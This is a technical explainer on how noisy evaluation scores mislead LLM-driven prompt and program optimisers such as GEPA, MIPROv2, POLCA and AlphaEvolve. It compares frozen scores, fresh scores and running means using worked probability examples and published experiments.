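One possible reason is that these loops reused their tasks. An incumbent that scored high by luck keeps that score on those tasks, and every later candidate has to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It would block harmful rewrites as well as good ones, so a search could stall instead of declining. In their runs with 16 tasks, accepted changes overstated their gain by 5.2 points when the incumbent had itself won an earlier comparison, while the formula predicts 9.7 points for new tasks. The smaller overstatement is consistent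 with lock-in, though they did not isolate the cause.

### Evolved code pipelines

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) used an evolutionary search to combine small language models into pipelines that write Python code. One model writes a program, a test runs it, and if the program fails, a model tries to repair it. The search chose the models, their prompts and temperatures, and the number of repair steps. Each generation had 20 pipelines, and each pipeline made one attempt at each of the same 25 HumanEval problems. The search kept the top two for the next generation and bred the other 18 from pipelines that had scored best in random groups of three.

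McAndrews then ran the main pipelines five times on all 164 problems, and the averages were 5 to 7% lower than the earlier single-run results. The best evolved pipeline fell from 106 solved problems to 98.2, and two pipelines that McAndrews had designed by hand fell from 101 to 93.6 and from 99 to 94.0. McAndrews concludes that a search with one evaluation per pipeline picks lucky pipelines over good ones, and recommends averaging three to five evaluations of each.

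The recommendation is sensible, but these drops are weak evidence for it. The score of a Llama model working alone also fell, from 82 problems in a single run to 76.6 in the repeats, even though the search did not choose that configuration. Without selection, a single run should be too low as often as it is too high. Selection may have entered in another way, such as through which single runs were compared, or conditions may have changed between the single runs and the repeats.

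Scores from inside the search fit the winner's curse better. The best evolved pipeline solved 21 of its 25 problems, or 84%, but averaged 60% on the full benchmark. If 20 pipelines all have a true rate of 0.6, the noise on 25 problems has a standard deviation of about 0.098, and the formula gives an expected highest score of 0.6 + 1.87 × 0.098 = 0.78. Over several generations, the highest score could easily reach 0.84 by luck. An easy sample is a less likely explanation, because the search had balanced these 25 problems for difficulty. In another search without this balancing, the winner solved 22 of 25 problems but averaged only 93.8 of the full 164, while a pipeline that had solved 21 of 25 averaged 98.2.

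A selected candidate's score does not always fall on remeasurement, and a fall can have causes other than selection on noisy scores. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) ran two searches for reward functions that help a game-playing agent learn. Each search had 120 candidates, and Metoyer remeasured the top three from each with new random seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of all three from the adaptive search fell by 0.10 to 0.18. The scores of all three from the random search rose by 0.02 to 0.11, although they too had been selected on noisy scores. Metoyer names the different seeds used for the two searches as a possible explanation, but did not test it.

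### Comparing the best of 36 prompts with chance

One way to judge a winning score is to calculate what luck alone would have produced. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) reports this calculation for prompts that tell the model Gemma 3 12B how to classify text. The model judged whether each of 3,584 comments from CivilComments, a collection of online comments, was toxic, using a starting prompt and 36 alternatives. Optimisers such as GEPA produced 25 of the alternatives, and the other 11 were the starting prompt with one line changed. Each prompt's score was its accuracy on whichever of eight identity groups it handled worst, with toxic and harmless comments weighted equally.

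A researcher who scores 36 prompts on this test set and reports the highest score is using the test set to select a prompt, so the winner's curse applies even though the optimisers had not used these comments.

To find the effect of chance, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 samples with replacement from the test comments and calculated every prompt's gain on each sample. They then subtracted each prompt's gain on the actual test set from its gain on each sample. This sets all the true gains to zero but keeps the noise, including the noise that prompts share because they classify the same comments. The largest of the 36 remaining gains in each sample, averaged over all the samples, is the gain that the best of 36 useless prompts would be expected to show.

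They repeated the analysis on toxic comments in six languages and on MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and the groups are ten genres of text.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Best observed gain | Average best gain by chance | Samples in which chance did at least as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CivilComments | 36 | +0.019 | +0.027 | 74% |
| MultiNLI | 33 | +0.038 | +0.014 | 1.4% |
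| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | +0.034 | +0.019 | 13% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than luck alone would be expected to produce. Reporting this as an improvement would have meant reporting noise. On MultiNLI, the best gain was 2.7 times the gain expected from luck alone, so at least some of it is real.

Accuracy on the worst group is noisy because each group contains only a fraction of the test examples. Chance produced gains about three times as large on this measure as on accuracy over the whole test set. However, the null result on CivilComments holds for both measures. Over the whole test set, the best prompt gained 0.007, while chance would give 0.008.

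A gain small enough to be due to chance can still hide an improvement. In the multilingual test, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by a statistically significant 0.061. German then became the worst language, so the score for the worst group rose by only 0.024.

Even the real gains on MultiNLI depended on the model. Marchenko and Somov took two prompts that had significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on its worst genre and gave them unchanged to GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. Both prompts significantly lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on that genre, while one lowered Qwen3-235B's and the other made no clear difference to it.

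## Frozen scores, fresh scores and running means

A lucky score affects a search for as long as the optimiser relies on it. Some optimisers freeze scores, measuring each candidate once and never updating the result. Others discard them and evaluate both candidates again at every comparison. A third option is to keep a running mean, the average of all the scores a candidate has received so far.

### One lucky incumbent, three treatments

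Suppose the shop agent's current instructions have a true rate of 0.4 but resolved seven of their first ten requests by luck. The language model then writes a better version, with a true rate of 0.5, and the optimiser tries it on ten new customers.

If the optimiser has frozen the incumbent's score, the better version must resolve at least eight of its ten requests to beat 0.7. The chance of that is 5.5%, so the loop would need to try about 18 versions of this quality, on average, before one replaced the incumbent. The new incumbent's score would then be frozen at 0.8 or more, making the next replacement harder.

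If the optimiser scores both versions afresh, the incumbent also handles ten new customers and its earlier lucky score no longer counts. The better version then wins 59% of the time, as in the earlier example of false rejection. But the loop discards sound measurements along with lucky ones, so the better version can later be replaced by a worse one. Once it is the incumbent, a rival with a true rate of 0.4 beats it in 25% of comparisons. Its chance of remaining the incumbent after facing ten such rivals is 0.75^10, or about 6%.

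With a running mean, the effect of the lucky score fades gradually. After ten more conversations, the incumbent's average falls to about (7 + 4)/20 = 0.55, and the better version beats it 34% of the time. After 90 more, the average is about 0.43 and the better version beats it 65% of the time.

The frozen score looks worst here, but it also keeps out versions that bring no improvement. A new version with a true rate of 0.4, the same as the incumbent's, beats a frozen 0.7 only 1.2% of the time, but it wins 41% of comparisons when both are scored afresh. Freezing also requires one new measurement per comparison instead of two, and it has no disadvantage if the evaluator gives a program the same score every time.

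### Archives that store one score per program

AlphaEvolve freezes each program's scores. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a language model writes the program, a worker process evaluates it, and the scores go into the database as the program joins the pool for selection. A lock prevents two workers from scoring the same program. This saves money, but a second score would be useful if the evaluator is noisy. Engineers who want repeated evaluations can run them inside the evaluator and have it return the average.

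OpenEvolve lets users write their own rule for when a new program replaces an old one. In the example on its package page, the rule compares the two programs' stored scores without running either program again.

Both systems organise their archives with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides candidates into a grid of cells by their characteristics. One axis might be a program's length and the other its memory use. MAP-Elites picks a parent from the grid, changes it, and evaluates the result once. The new candidate goes into the cell that matches its characteristics if that cell is empty or the candidate outscores the occupant. The grid preserves variety because a short program competes only with other short programs. AlphaEvolve's version also tracks the best program on each metric, according to Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*.

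A lucky occupant blocks only its own cell, so one bad measurement does less damage than in a loop with a single incumbent. But each cell keeps its highest score, so the winner's curse applies in every cell that receives several candidates. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) notes that lucky solutions can replace good ones, which lowers the true quality of the collection. Noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell if its characteristics vary from run to run, as a simulated robot's gait might.

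Researchers in evolutionary robotics tried several remedies before language models wrote the candidates. The simplest, MAP-Elites-sampling, evaluates every solution a fixed number of times before adding it to the grid. That number is hard to choose because too few repeats leave the scores unreliable and too many slow the search. Adaptive-sampling, from 2019, gives some solutions more repeats than others and deletes those whose behaviour too often falls in another cell. It takes less computation than fixed repeats but still converges much more slowly than ordinary MAP-Elites.

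Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, introduce Deep-Grid, which estimates a solution's performance without repeated evaluations, using similar solutions already evaluated during the search. They tested it on a standard optimisation problem, a robot arm and a simulated six-legged robot. The method depends on similar solutions performing similarly, which is more plausible for the settings of a robot's controller than for prompts, because changing one line of a prompt can alter many answers.

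### GEPA and MIPROv2

GEPA uses fresh scores for one decision and frozen scores for the others. In Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm, the optimiser chooses a parent prompt from its pool and runs it on a new minibatch of tasks. A language model rewrites the prompt based on the results, and the optimiser runs the rewrite on the same minibatch. If the rewrite scores higher, it joins the pool. Neither the parent's earlier luck nor differences in task difficulty affect this comparison.

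The comparison is still very noisy because the minibatch contains only three tasks by default, according to *GEPA in depth*, the GEPA guide from DSPy, a widely used library for building language-model programs. GEPA's documentation page *Acceptance Criterion* states that the rewrite's total must be strictly higher, so ties count as failures unless the user changes the setting. If tasks are pass-or-fail and their results are independent, a rewrite that raises the true pass rate from 0.4 to 0.5 would be accepted 44% of the time, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 would be accepted 25% of the time. Using the same tasks for both prompts should improve these odds somewhat.

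GEPA returns a bad rewrite that passes only if it also has the highest average score on the validation set at the end of the run. GEPA runs the rewrite once on every validation task and stores the scores. These scores are frozen, meaning that they never change, so when Hu and Tang studied GEPA, they could work out from the logs which prompt it would have returned at any point in the run.

They found that the frozen scores could be far too high. With 16 validation tasks and a budget of 1,000 metric calls, GEPA's scores rose by 38.8 percentage points on TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, but the held-out gain was only 19.2 points. On bank customers' questions, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points respectively. With 256 validation tasks, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

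The frozen scores also determine which prompts GEPA rewrites. For each validation task, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning the other scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto front, and GEPA picks each of them as a parent with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the top score.

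A single lucky run can put a prompt on this front. If every prompt solves a hard task in 10% of runs, and ten prompts get one run each, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 39%. The successful prompt then cannot be dominated, however poorly it does on everything else, until another prompt also solves that task.

The weighting limits the harm, since a prompt that leads on one task becomes a parent far less often than one that leads on twenty. Spreading the rewrites over several parents may also protect the search from a prompt that ranks first by luck. Agrawal and colleagues found that spreading them beat always rewriting the top scorer on all four benchmarks where they compared the two approaches, though they attribute this to escaping dead ends and did not measure the effect of noise.

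Re-measuring the whole pool would be hard to fit into GEPA's evaluation budget, most of which already goes to validation. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write code for graphics chips and other processors, they cached the model's outputs so that random sampling would not obscure the effect of prompt changes. A cache makes a score repeatable, but the stored output is still one random draw, so a score that was high by luck stays high each time the optimiser reads it.

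MIPROv2, another optimiser in DSPy, averages some of its scores. It writes a set of instructions before the search begins, then uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to try next using a statistical model of past scores. Each trial scores one choice of instructions on a minibatch. If MIPROv2 tries the same choice again, it averages the minibatch scores. It periodically runs the choice with the best average on the full validation set. MIPROv2 can average scores because its choices are fixed in advance and can be tried repeatedly, whereas GEPA keeps writing new prompts.

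The fuller evaluation in MIPROv2 can reveal that a prompt's high minibatch score was due to luck, but the validation set can also be too small. On the bank customers' questions with 16 validation tasks, Hu and Tang found that MIPROv2 returned prompts 1.6 points worse than the original, although the prompts' validation scores implied a gain of 5 points.

POLCA keeps a running mean for every stored candidate and uses it to decide which ones to build on, as Ren and colleagues describe.

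### Why noise acts like a temperature

Loops with fresh scores eventually stop improving. Suppose, for example, that the language model only ever proposes two versions of the instructions, with true rates of 0.4 and 0.5, and always proposes whichever one is not the incumbent. If each round scores both versions on ten conversations each, the proposed version replaces the incumbent 59% of the time when it is the better one and 25% of the time when it is the worse. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, so the better version is the incumbent in 59/(59 + 25), or 70%, of rounds. Running the loop longer won't raise this share, but using 100 conversations per version raises it to 93%.

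Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, extends this argument to searches over many candidates. The comparison with temperature comes from physics, where a cold system stays close to its lowest-energy states and a hot one often moves out of them. Noisy scores have the same effect on a search as heat, because they let worse candidates replace better ones. Under the conditions below, the share of time that the loop spends on candidate c is

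share(c) = p0(c) × e^(β × mu(c)) / Z.

Here p0(c) is the share of time the loop would spend on c if it accepted every rewrite, and Z makes the shares add up to 1. The number β measures selection pressure and corresponds to inverse temperature. When β is zero, scores have no influence. When β is large, the loop spends nearly all its time on the best candidates the language model can reach.

The formula is exact under two main assumptions. The first is that every comparison uses new noise, and the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The second is that rewriting is reversible, meaning that a loop that accepted every rewrite would go from any candidate A to any candidate B as often as from B to A. Language models may well violate this, for example if they add rules to a prompt more readily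 than they remove them. The loop must also be able to move between all the candidates, and must have run long enough that its starting point no longer matters.

For other symmetric noise, Li proves an approximate version for rewrites that change a candidate only slightly. If each score has normal noise with standard deviation σ, β is about 1.128/σ. For the shop agent, ten conversations give σ = 0.155 and β = 7.3, so raising the true rate by 0.1 multiplies a candidate's share of the time by e^0.73, or about 2.1. With 100 conversations, β is 23 and the factor is 10.

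When both rivals attempt the same new minibatch of m tasks, as in GEPA, the formula becomes

β = 1.596 × √m / τ,

where τ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two candidates' scores on a single task. Selection pressure therefore grows with the square root of the minibatch size, and doubling it takes four times as many tasks. This version needs further approximations. The noise in the minibatch average should be roughly normal, and τ should be similar for all the pairs that the search compares. With very small minibatches and pass-or-fail scores, neither is likely.

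The average true score at which the loop levels off depends on β and on what the language model writes when there is no selection among its rewrites. A better evaluator or a better proposer can raise this level. A loop that starts from an unusually good candidate will on average lose quality until it falls to the same level. An optimiser could avoid this loss by returning the best candidate it has visited, but it would need more evaluations to identify that candidate.

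None of this applies to frozen scores, where the incumbent's recorded score can only rise because a new candidate must beat it to get in. If the noise has no upper limit, the recorded score grows without limit, and if scores are capped at 100%, it can get stuck there. The effect on the true score depends on the rewrites. If each new candidate is independent of the last, the search amounts to drawing many candidates and keeping the top scorer. It can do much better if rewriting a good candidate tends to produce another good one.

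Li compared the methods in a simulation where a candidate's true quality is a single number and a rewrite's quality has a correlation of 0.9 with its parent's. The table shows the true quality of the returned candidate, in standard deviations above the average of a fresh sample. All methods had the same number of evaluations, so the loop with fresh scores made half as many comparisons.

| Noise in one score | Evaluations | Best of independent samples | Frozen scores | Fresh scores |
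| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 32 | 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1 standard deviation | 512 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 1.17 |
| 1 standard deviation | 8,192 | 2.69 | 3.52 | 1.14 |
| 1/3 standard deviation | 32 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 1.39 |
| 1/3 standard deviation | 512 | 2.88 | 6.01 | 3.63 |
| 1/3 standard deviation | 8,192 | 3.60 | 9.16 | 3.70 |

Fresh scores led to a plateau, as predicted, while frozen scores produced better candidates at every budget. In this model, a rewrite always has some chance of being good enough to beat an inflated record, and the high threshold rejects nearly all others. The record became steadily less accurate. At the higher noise level, it was 1.98 standard deviations too high after 32 evaluations and 3.62 too high after 8,192.

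### Predictions for real language-model searches

Li then tested whether the temperature formula could predict how far real searches would get. In the main task, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote a short Python function for bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The score is a lower bound on the number of bins needed, divided by the number the program used. Li ran every program on the same 200 problems and treated its average score as its true quality, so the only noise came from drawing minibatches of 1, 4, 16 or 64 of those problems.

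For each setting, Li first estimated p0 and τ from 24 separate runs in which the model rewrote programs 100 times in a row with no selection. Li recorded the predicted level before the search began, then ran the search for 150 steps and averaged the incumbent's true quality over the last 50.

Larger minibatches led to better programs in six of seven settings, one of which used a travelling-salesman problem instead of bin packing. This supports the general idea, but any theory in which noise weakens selection would predict it. The predicted sizes of the gains were wrong. When the model edited the existing program, the search achieved only 62 to 88% of the predicted gain over unselected rewriting, depending on the setting. When Li asked for a substantially different program each time, it achieved 109 to 119%. The shortfalls were small, at 0.0008 to 0.0024, but increasing the minibatch from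 one problem to 64 raised quality by only 0.0028 to 0.0041. On the travelling-salesman problem, results varied too much between runs to test the prediction.

Searches fell further short of the prediction when a program's quality was more strongly correlated with its parent's. This correlation was about 0.9 for small edits and close to zero for complete rewrites. The direction of the relationship held in two new settings. A formula for its size passed the test Li had set in advance, but it failed for small edits after Li corrected an error in the statistics.

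The shortfalls may have arisen because 150 steps were too few. Li extended some searches to 300 steps and also started some from a very good program. These should have declined to the predicted level and stayed there, but with small edits they fell below it. Li also started searches from twelve programs of equal measured quality. Searches from programs that an earlier search had selected ended slightly lower than searches from programs found without selection, though the difference was fragile. The searches had not reached a common level after 300 steps, so it is unclear whether the formula describes where they would eventually settle.

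The prediction was also wrong for prompts, but this time it was too low. Haiku rewrote a prompt for counting letters in lists of words, and another copy of Haiku answered 100 questions with each version. With minibatches of four questions, Li predicted an accuracy of 0.474 for small edits and 0.674 for bolder ones, but the searches reached 0.756 and 0.781. The relationship with parent-child correlation also reversed, since the small edits had the higher correlation and exceeded their prediction by more.

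Li suggests, but did not test, that the calibration runs were too short. When Haiku made small edits with no selection, the prompts kept getting worse, with average accuracy falling from 0.61 over the first ten steps to 0.41 by step 40. The prediction used prompts from the second half of these runs, none of which scored above 0.73, so it could not exceed 0.73.

Luck may also have raised the observed accuracies. Haiku answered each question only once per prompt, and Li stored the answers. Every fresh minibatch reused these frozen answers, so a prompt with a lucky set kept its advantage for the whole search. This noise was not negligible. The starting prompt, "Answer the questions.", scored 0.50 in one evaluation and 0.48 in another, but the results differed on 34 of the 100 questions.

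### Frozen and fresh scores in the same search

Li compared frozen and fresh scores directly in one exploratory experiment, on bin packing with Haiku. Both methods used the same number of evaluations, up to 400 minibatches per run. Frozen scores had done better in the simulation, but here the average true quality was slightly lower with frozen scores at all four minibatch sizes, by 0.0003 to 0.0012. None of these differences was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

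The recorded scores were much less accurate than the similar results suggest. The final incumbent's frozen score was 0.0151 too high with one problem per minibatch and 0.0015 too high with 64. The larger error was about three times the improvement in true quality from using 64 problems instead of one. The inflated scores also almost stopped the searches from accepting new programs. With minibatches of four, searches accepted an average of 0.3 programs in the second half of a run with frozen scores, compared with 10.3 with fresh scores.

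Frozen scores probably lost their advantage because the two programs were no longer compared on the same problems. A loop with fresh scores runs both programs on one minibatch, so the difficulty of the problems cancels out. A frozen score comes from an earlier minibatch, which may have been easier. In this experiment, that made the noise in a comparison 1.87 times as large. When Li gave frozen scores the same disadvantage in the simulation, they did no better than fresh ones up to about 500 evaluations in most settings, and moved ahead only later. Giving both programs fresh scores on different minibatches would settle the question, but Li did not run that experiment.

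An optimiser can freeze scores and still test every candidate on the same tasks, as GEPA does with its validation set. The frozen scores include any luck in the stored runs and the error from choosing those particular tasks. Hu and Tang instead drew a new selection set in every round. This did not raise the final held-out gain, but they tested it in only one setting with three runs. Neither they nor Li tested a loop that keeps the incumbent's old scores and averages new ones into them.

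## How running means change which candidates survive

POLCA, the optimiser of Ren and colleagues, has no single incumbent. Every candidate that it accepts stays in a pool ranked by running mean, and in each round it measures the leaders again and asks a language model to rewrite them. (The name stands for Prioritized Optimization with Local Contextual Aggregation.)

### One iteration of POLCA

For the shop agent, Ren and colleagues let POLCA work on five candidates and two tasks at a time. An iteration begins when the optimiser draws a minibatch of two customers at random from its ten training tasks. It draws with replacement, so the same customer can come up twice. It then takes the five candidates with the highest means and runs each of them with both customers, which makes ten conversations that can run in parallel. The results update the five means. If a candidate has N earlier scores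 and b new ones,

new mean = (N × old mean + sum of the b new scores) / (N + b).

Every score counts equally in a candidate's running mean, however old it is. If a candidate has succeeded in seven of ten trials and now fails with both customers, its mean drops from 0.70 to 7/12, or 0.58. Candidates outside the top five keep their existing means.

Next, the language model writes a new version of each of the five, using the latest transcripts and a summary of the whole search. A filter discards any rewrite that is too similar to a stored candidate. The optimiser runs the remaining rewrites with the same two customers, adds them to the pool with these first scores, and sorts the pool again. When the budget runs out, POLCA returns the candidate with the highest mean score.

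POLCA can add a rewritten prompt to the pool even if it doesn't beat its parent. GEPA discards a prompt that scores badly on an unlucky minibatch, whereas POLCA stores it with a low mean, which can rise if the optimiser measures the prompt again.

Ren and colleagues built POLCA in the Trace library, whose general search routine also runs all new candidates on the same tasks, according to AgentOpt's *search template* in the Trace documentation. But POLCA ranks candidates by their overall means, which come from different customers. Suppose a parent has a mean of 0.50 after 40 trials, and the two customers in the new minibatch have easy requests. Parent and rewrite both succeed twice, which raises the parent's mean to 22/42, or 0.52, and gives the rewrite a mean of 1.00. The rewrite goes to the top of the pool even though it did no better than its parent on the same tasks, and only later rounds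 can correct the ranking.

Other searches differ from POLCA mainly in how they rank candidates. If the optimiser ranks them by creation time and takes only the newest, it performs sequential revision. If it ranks new candidates by their first scores and gives all older ones a priority of minus infinity, it performs a beam search like that of Pryzant and colleagues. An engineer can also get these searches in Trace by changing settings such as the memory size, as AgentOpt's *opto.features.priority_search.examples* shows. With a memory of one, the optimiser has no old candidates to return to, so a running mean has nothing to correct.

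### Lucky and unlucky first scores

Ren and colleagues write in their lay summary that measuring the most promising candidates again averages out lucky or unlucky scores. This is easy to confirm for lucky scores.

Suppose the pool holds two prompts for the shop agent, and in each round the optimiser tests only the prompt with the higher running mean. Prompt B has a true success rate of 0.4 but resolved seven of its first ten requests. Prompt C has a true rate of 0.5 and resolved five of ten. B leads by 0.70 to 0.50, so the optimiser tests B next. If B now succeeds at exactly its true rate, its mean after 20 more trials is (7 + 8)/30 = 0.50, level with C's. The actual number of trials needed varies widely, but its average is also 20, and B's mean is certain to fall to C's eventually because it converges to 0.4. The optimiser can then test C.

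Now replace C with prompt A, which also has a true rate of 0.5 but resolved only three of its first ten requests. B's mean falls as before, but it settles near 0.4, still above A's mean of 0.3. The chance that B's mean ever drops to 0.3 is less than 3%. In nearly all searches, the optimiser therefore never measures A again and returns B, the worse prompt.

The table shows what would happen if the optimiser kept measuring both and each succeeded at its true rate.

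| Further trials of each prompt | B's mean | A's mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

A's average score would equal the leader's after 40 more trials of each. Averaging corrects scores that are too low as well as it corrects scores that are too high, but A never gets those trials under a rule that measures only the leader.

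*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves a general version for a fixed set of options. Under its assumptions, a rule that always picks the option with the highest mean eventually settles on one option forever. That option's mean converges to its true rate, so luck alone cannot keep it in first place. The other options get no further trials, so the errors in their means are never corrected.

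Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect can occur even if the learner only samples less after a bad result, rather than stopping altogether. In his example, a learner takes two samples from a source with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples; if it is negative, only one more. A first average of +1 shrinks on average to 2/12, or 0.17, because ten new samples dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is below zero in 58.7% of cases, even though every sample is unbiased and the learner simply averages them.

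Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that under most rules that favour high scorers, the measured mean of every option, good or bad, is too low on average. For example, if two prompts each have a true rate of 0.5, each gets one trial, and a third trial goes to the leader (or to the first prompt if they tie), their formula shows that each prompt's mean is 0.0625 too low on average. In a simulation with three options, when the rule always measured the leader, the error in the best option's mean persisted through 500 rounds. In some runs the rule had settled on a worse option, which can happen only if the best option's mean is too low.

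Ranking by the mean therefore corrects lucky scores reliably, but it corrects unlucky ones only if the means above them fall far enough. This is still better than freezing scores, which leaves both kinds of error in place.

### Measuring several candidates per round

POLCA measures the top five candidates rather than only the leader, which gives unlucky candidates a better chance. Suppose five prompts with a true rate of 0.4 have each resolved five of their first ten requests, and A is in sixth place with three out of ten. When trials come in pairs, each of the five has roughly a 12% chance of ever falling to A's level. If only the leader gets new trials, A gets more only after all five have fallen that far, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000. If all five get new trials in every round, A moves into the top five once any one of them has fallen that far, which has a nearly 50%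 chance of happening if the five prompts' results are independent.

In a pool of five or fewer, every candidate gets new trials, so an unlucky one recovers as in the table. This protection weakens as the pool fills up, because even a rewrite with a true rate of 0.4 has a 64% chance of resolving at least one of its first two requests, which puts it above A. After a few rounds, A may be in fifteenth place rather than sixth.

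The asymmetry is sharper when a new prompt starts with two trials rather than ten. If the trials are independent, a prompt with a true rate of 0.5 fails both in 25% of cases and enters the pool with a mean of zero. Once the pool holds five candidates that have each succeeded at least once, that prompt will never get another trial, because their means can never fall to zero. A prompt with a true rate of 0.4 succeeds twice in 16% of cases and enters at the top with a mean of 1.00, but ten more trials will typically bring it down to (2 + 4)/12, or 0.50.

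Ren and colleagues argue that their design lets the optimiser revisit promising candidates whose means are temporarily low. This is true of candidates just behind the leaders, but not of a good candidate that failed its first two trials in a large pool. One remedy, which they use in their theoretical analysis, is to add a bonus for candidates with few measurements.

A single false rejection matters less if the pool contains other candidates of the same quality. The chance that a prompt with a true rate of 0.5 resolves three or fewer of its first ten requests is 17%, but the chance that three such prompts all do so is 0.5%. Research on bandits has found a similar effect. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020), rules that pick the option with the highest mean do well when there are many options. They get "free exploration"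 because when the leading option's mean falls, the rule tries another. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) likewise recommends the rule as a baseline when there are many options and few rounds, though it warns that the rule may try the best option only once.

Prompt optimisation often has many candidates and few trials. But one good candidate can replace another only if the language model has written several, and Hu and Tang found that most rewrites bring no improvement. When good rewrites are rare, losing one to an unlucky score can set the search back by many rounds.

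### The candidate that POLCA returns

The final choice depends on each prompt's mean score but not on the number of trials used to calculate it. A prompt that enters in the last round and succeeds in both of its trials has a mean of 1.00, so it beats one that has resolved 60 of 100 requests. If five new prompts, each with a true success rate of 0.4, enter in that round and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds twice is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. An engineer who uses the published rule should at least require a minimum number of trials before a prompt can win.

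The returned candidate's mean is also a poor forecast of its performance, though the direction of the error is harder to predict than with frozen scores. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three effects. Giving more trials to high scorers makes each option's mean too low on average, as Nie, Tian and colleagues found. Choosing the option with the highest mean at the end biases the result upwards (the winner's curse), and so does stopping as soon as the results look good. For example, if an engineer tests a prompt with a true success rate of 0.5 until its first success, the recorded rate averages 0.69.

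The combined error can be positive or negative. A candidate that has led the pool for many rounds has had many trials, so its mean is close to its true rate. The upward error is largest for recently added candidates.

### Fresh feedback for the next rewrite

Running a candidate again also produces new text for the language model to learn from. Ren and colleagues present this as a second benefit of repeated measurement, particularly when an LLM judge writes the feedback. Suppose a program has a flaw that the judge mentions in 30% of its gradings. A single grading will probably give the language model no feedback about the flaw, but the chance that the judge mentions it at least once in five gradings is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

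New tasks can reveal new failures in the same way. The customer who wants to exchange both a keyboard and a lamp might be one of the ten in the training set. A minibatch of two includes this customer 19% of the time, so an agent tested only once will probably not face the request. Over ten rounds the chance rises to 88%, but an agent gets ten rounds only if it stays among the leaders. The best-ranked candidates therefore receive most of the new feedback as well as most of the new scores.

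OpenEvolve and the sequential search that Ren and colleagues built with DSPy usually collect feedback on a program once, even if they use it for several rewrites. GEPA collects new feedback each time it rewrites a parent, but does not update its stored scores. An optimiser that already reruns parents for their transcripts could keep running means with almost no extra computation.

More feedback does not always help, because an inconsistent judge may praise a feature in one round and criticise it in another. A rewrite that follows the latest comment could then undo an earlier improvement. Ren and colleagues did not test the effect of fresh feedback separately from that of more accurate means.

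A rewrite uses only the current round's transcripts directly. Earlier rounds influence it through the summariser, a separate language-model call that looks for patterns across the pool. The summariser uses a score threshold to divide the stored transcripts into successes and failures. For each candidate, it receives the candidate's text, one successful transcript and one failed transcript. Its recommendations go into every rewriting request in that round. Ren and colleagues compare this to momentum in numerical optimisation, where earlier steps still influence the direction of the next one.

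Noise can also mislead the summariser. If an agent resolves half of its requests, a success and a failure may differ only by chance, and the summariser may still turn the difference into a rule. Summarising also adds to the text the optimiser has to process. One 100-iteration run on the shop agent used about 31 million tokens for rewriting and summarising, nearly all of them input, not counting the conversations themselves.

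### Why a growing pool undermines averaging

A running mean becomes accurate only if its candidate gets enough trials, and each new candidate leaves fewer trials for the others. If POLCA accepted five rewrites in each of 100 rounds, it would store about 500 candidates and hold 2,000 conversations, an average of four per candidate. With four trials, the standard error of the mean for a prompt with a true rate of 0.4 is about 0.24, which is larger than most of the differences the optimiser is meant to detect.

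The leaders get more than four trials each, but many of those trials go to new prompts with lucky early results. Suppose again that each round adds five prompts with a true rate of 0.4. An average of 0.8 prompts per round succeed in both initial trials and enter with a mean of 1.00. Each then needs an average of ten more trials, or five rounds, before its mean falls to 0.50. At any time, therefore, about 0.8 × 5 = 4 of the five places go to prompts whose means have not yet fallen that far. A prompt with a true rate of 0.5 and an accurate mean has to compete for the one remaining place.

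Many of these new candidates may repeat earlier ideas. Ren and colleagues observe that a language model tends to produce similar rewrites over a long search, because it keeps receiving the same parents and many of the same tasks. POLCA therefore checks each rewrite for novelty before running any trials on it.

The check uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. If φ(c) is the embedding of candidate c, the filter accepts a rewrite c′ when

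‖φ(c′) − φ(c)‖ > ε for every candidate c in the pool.

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, and ε is a threshold the engineer chooses. When several rewrites arrive together, the filter first tests the one farthest from everything in the pool. If it accepts that rewrite, it recalculates the others' distances to include the new member, and it stops when every remaining rewrite is too close to some member. Two near-copies from the same round therefore can't both get in. Mathematicians call such a well-spaced set an ε-net.

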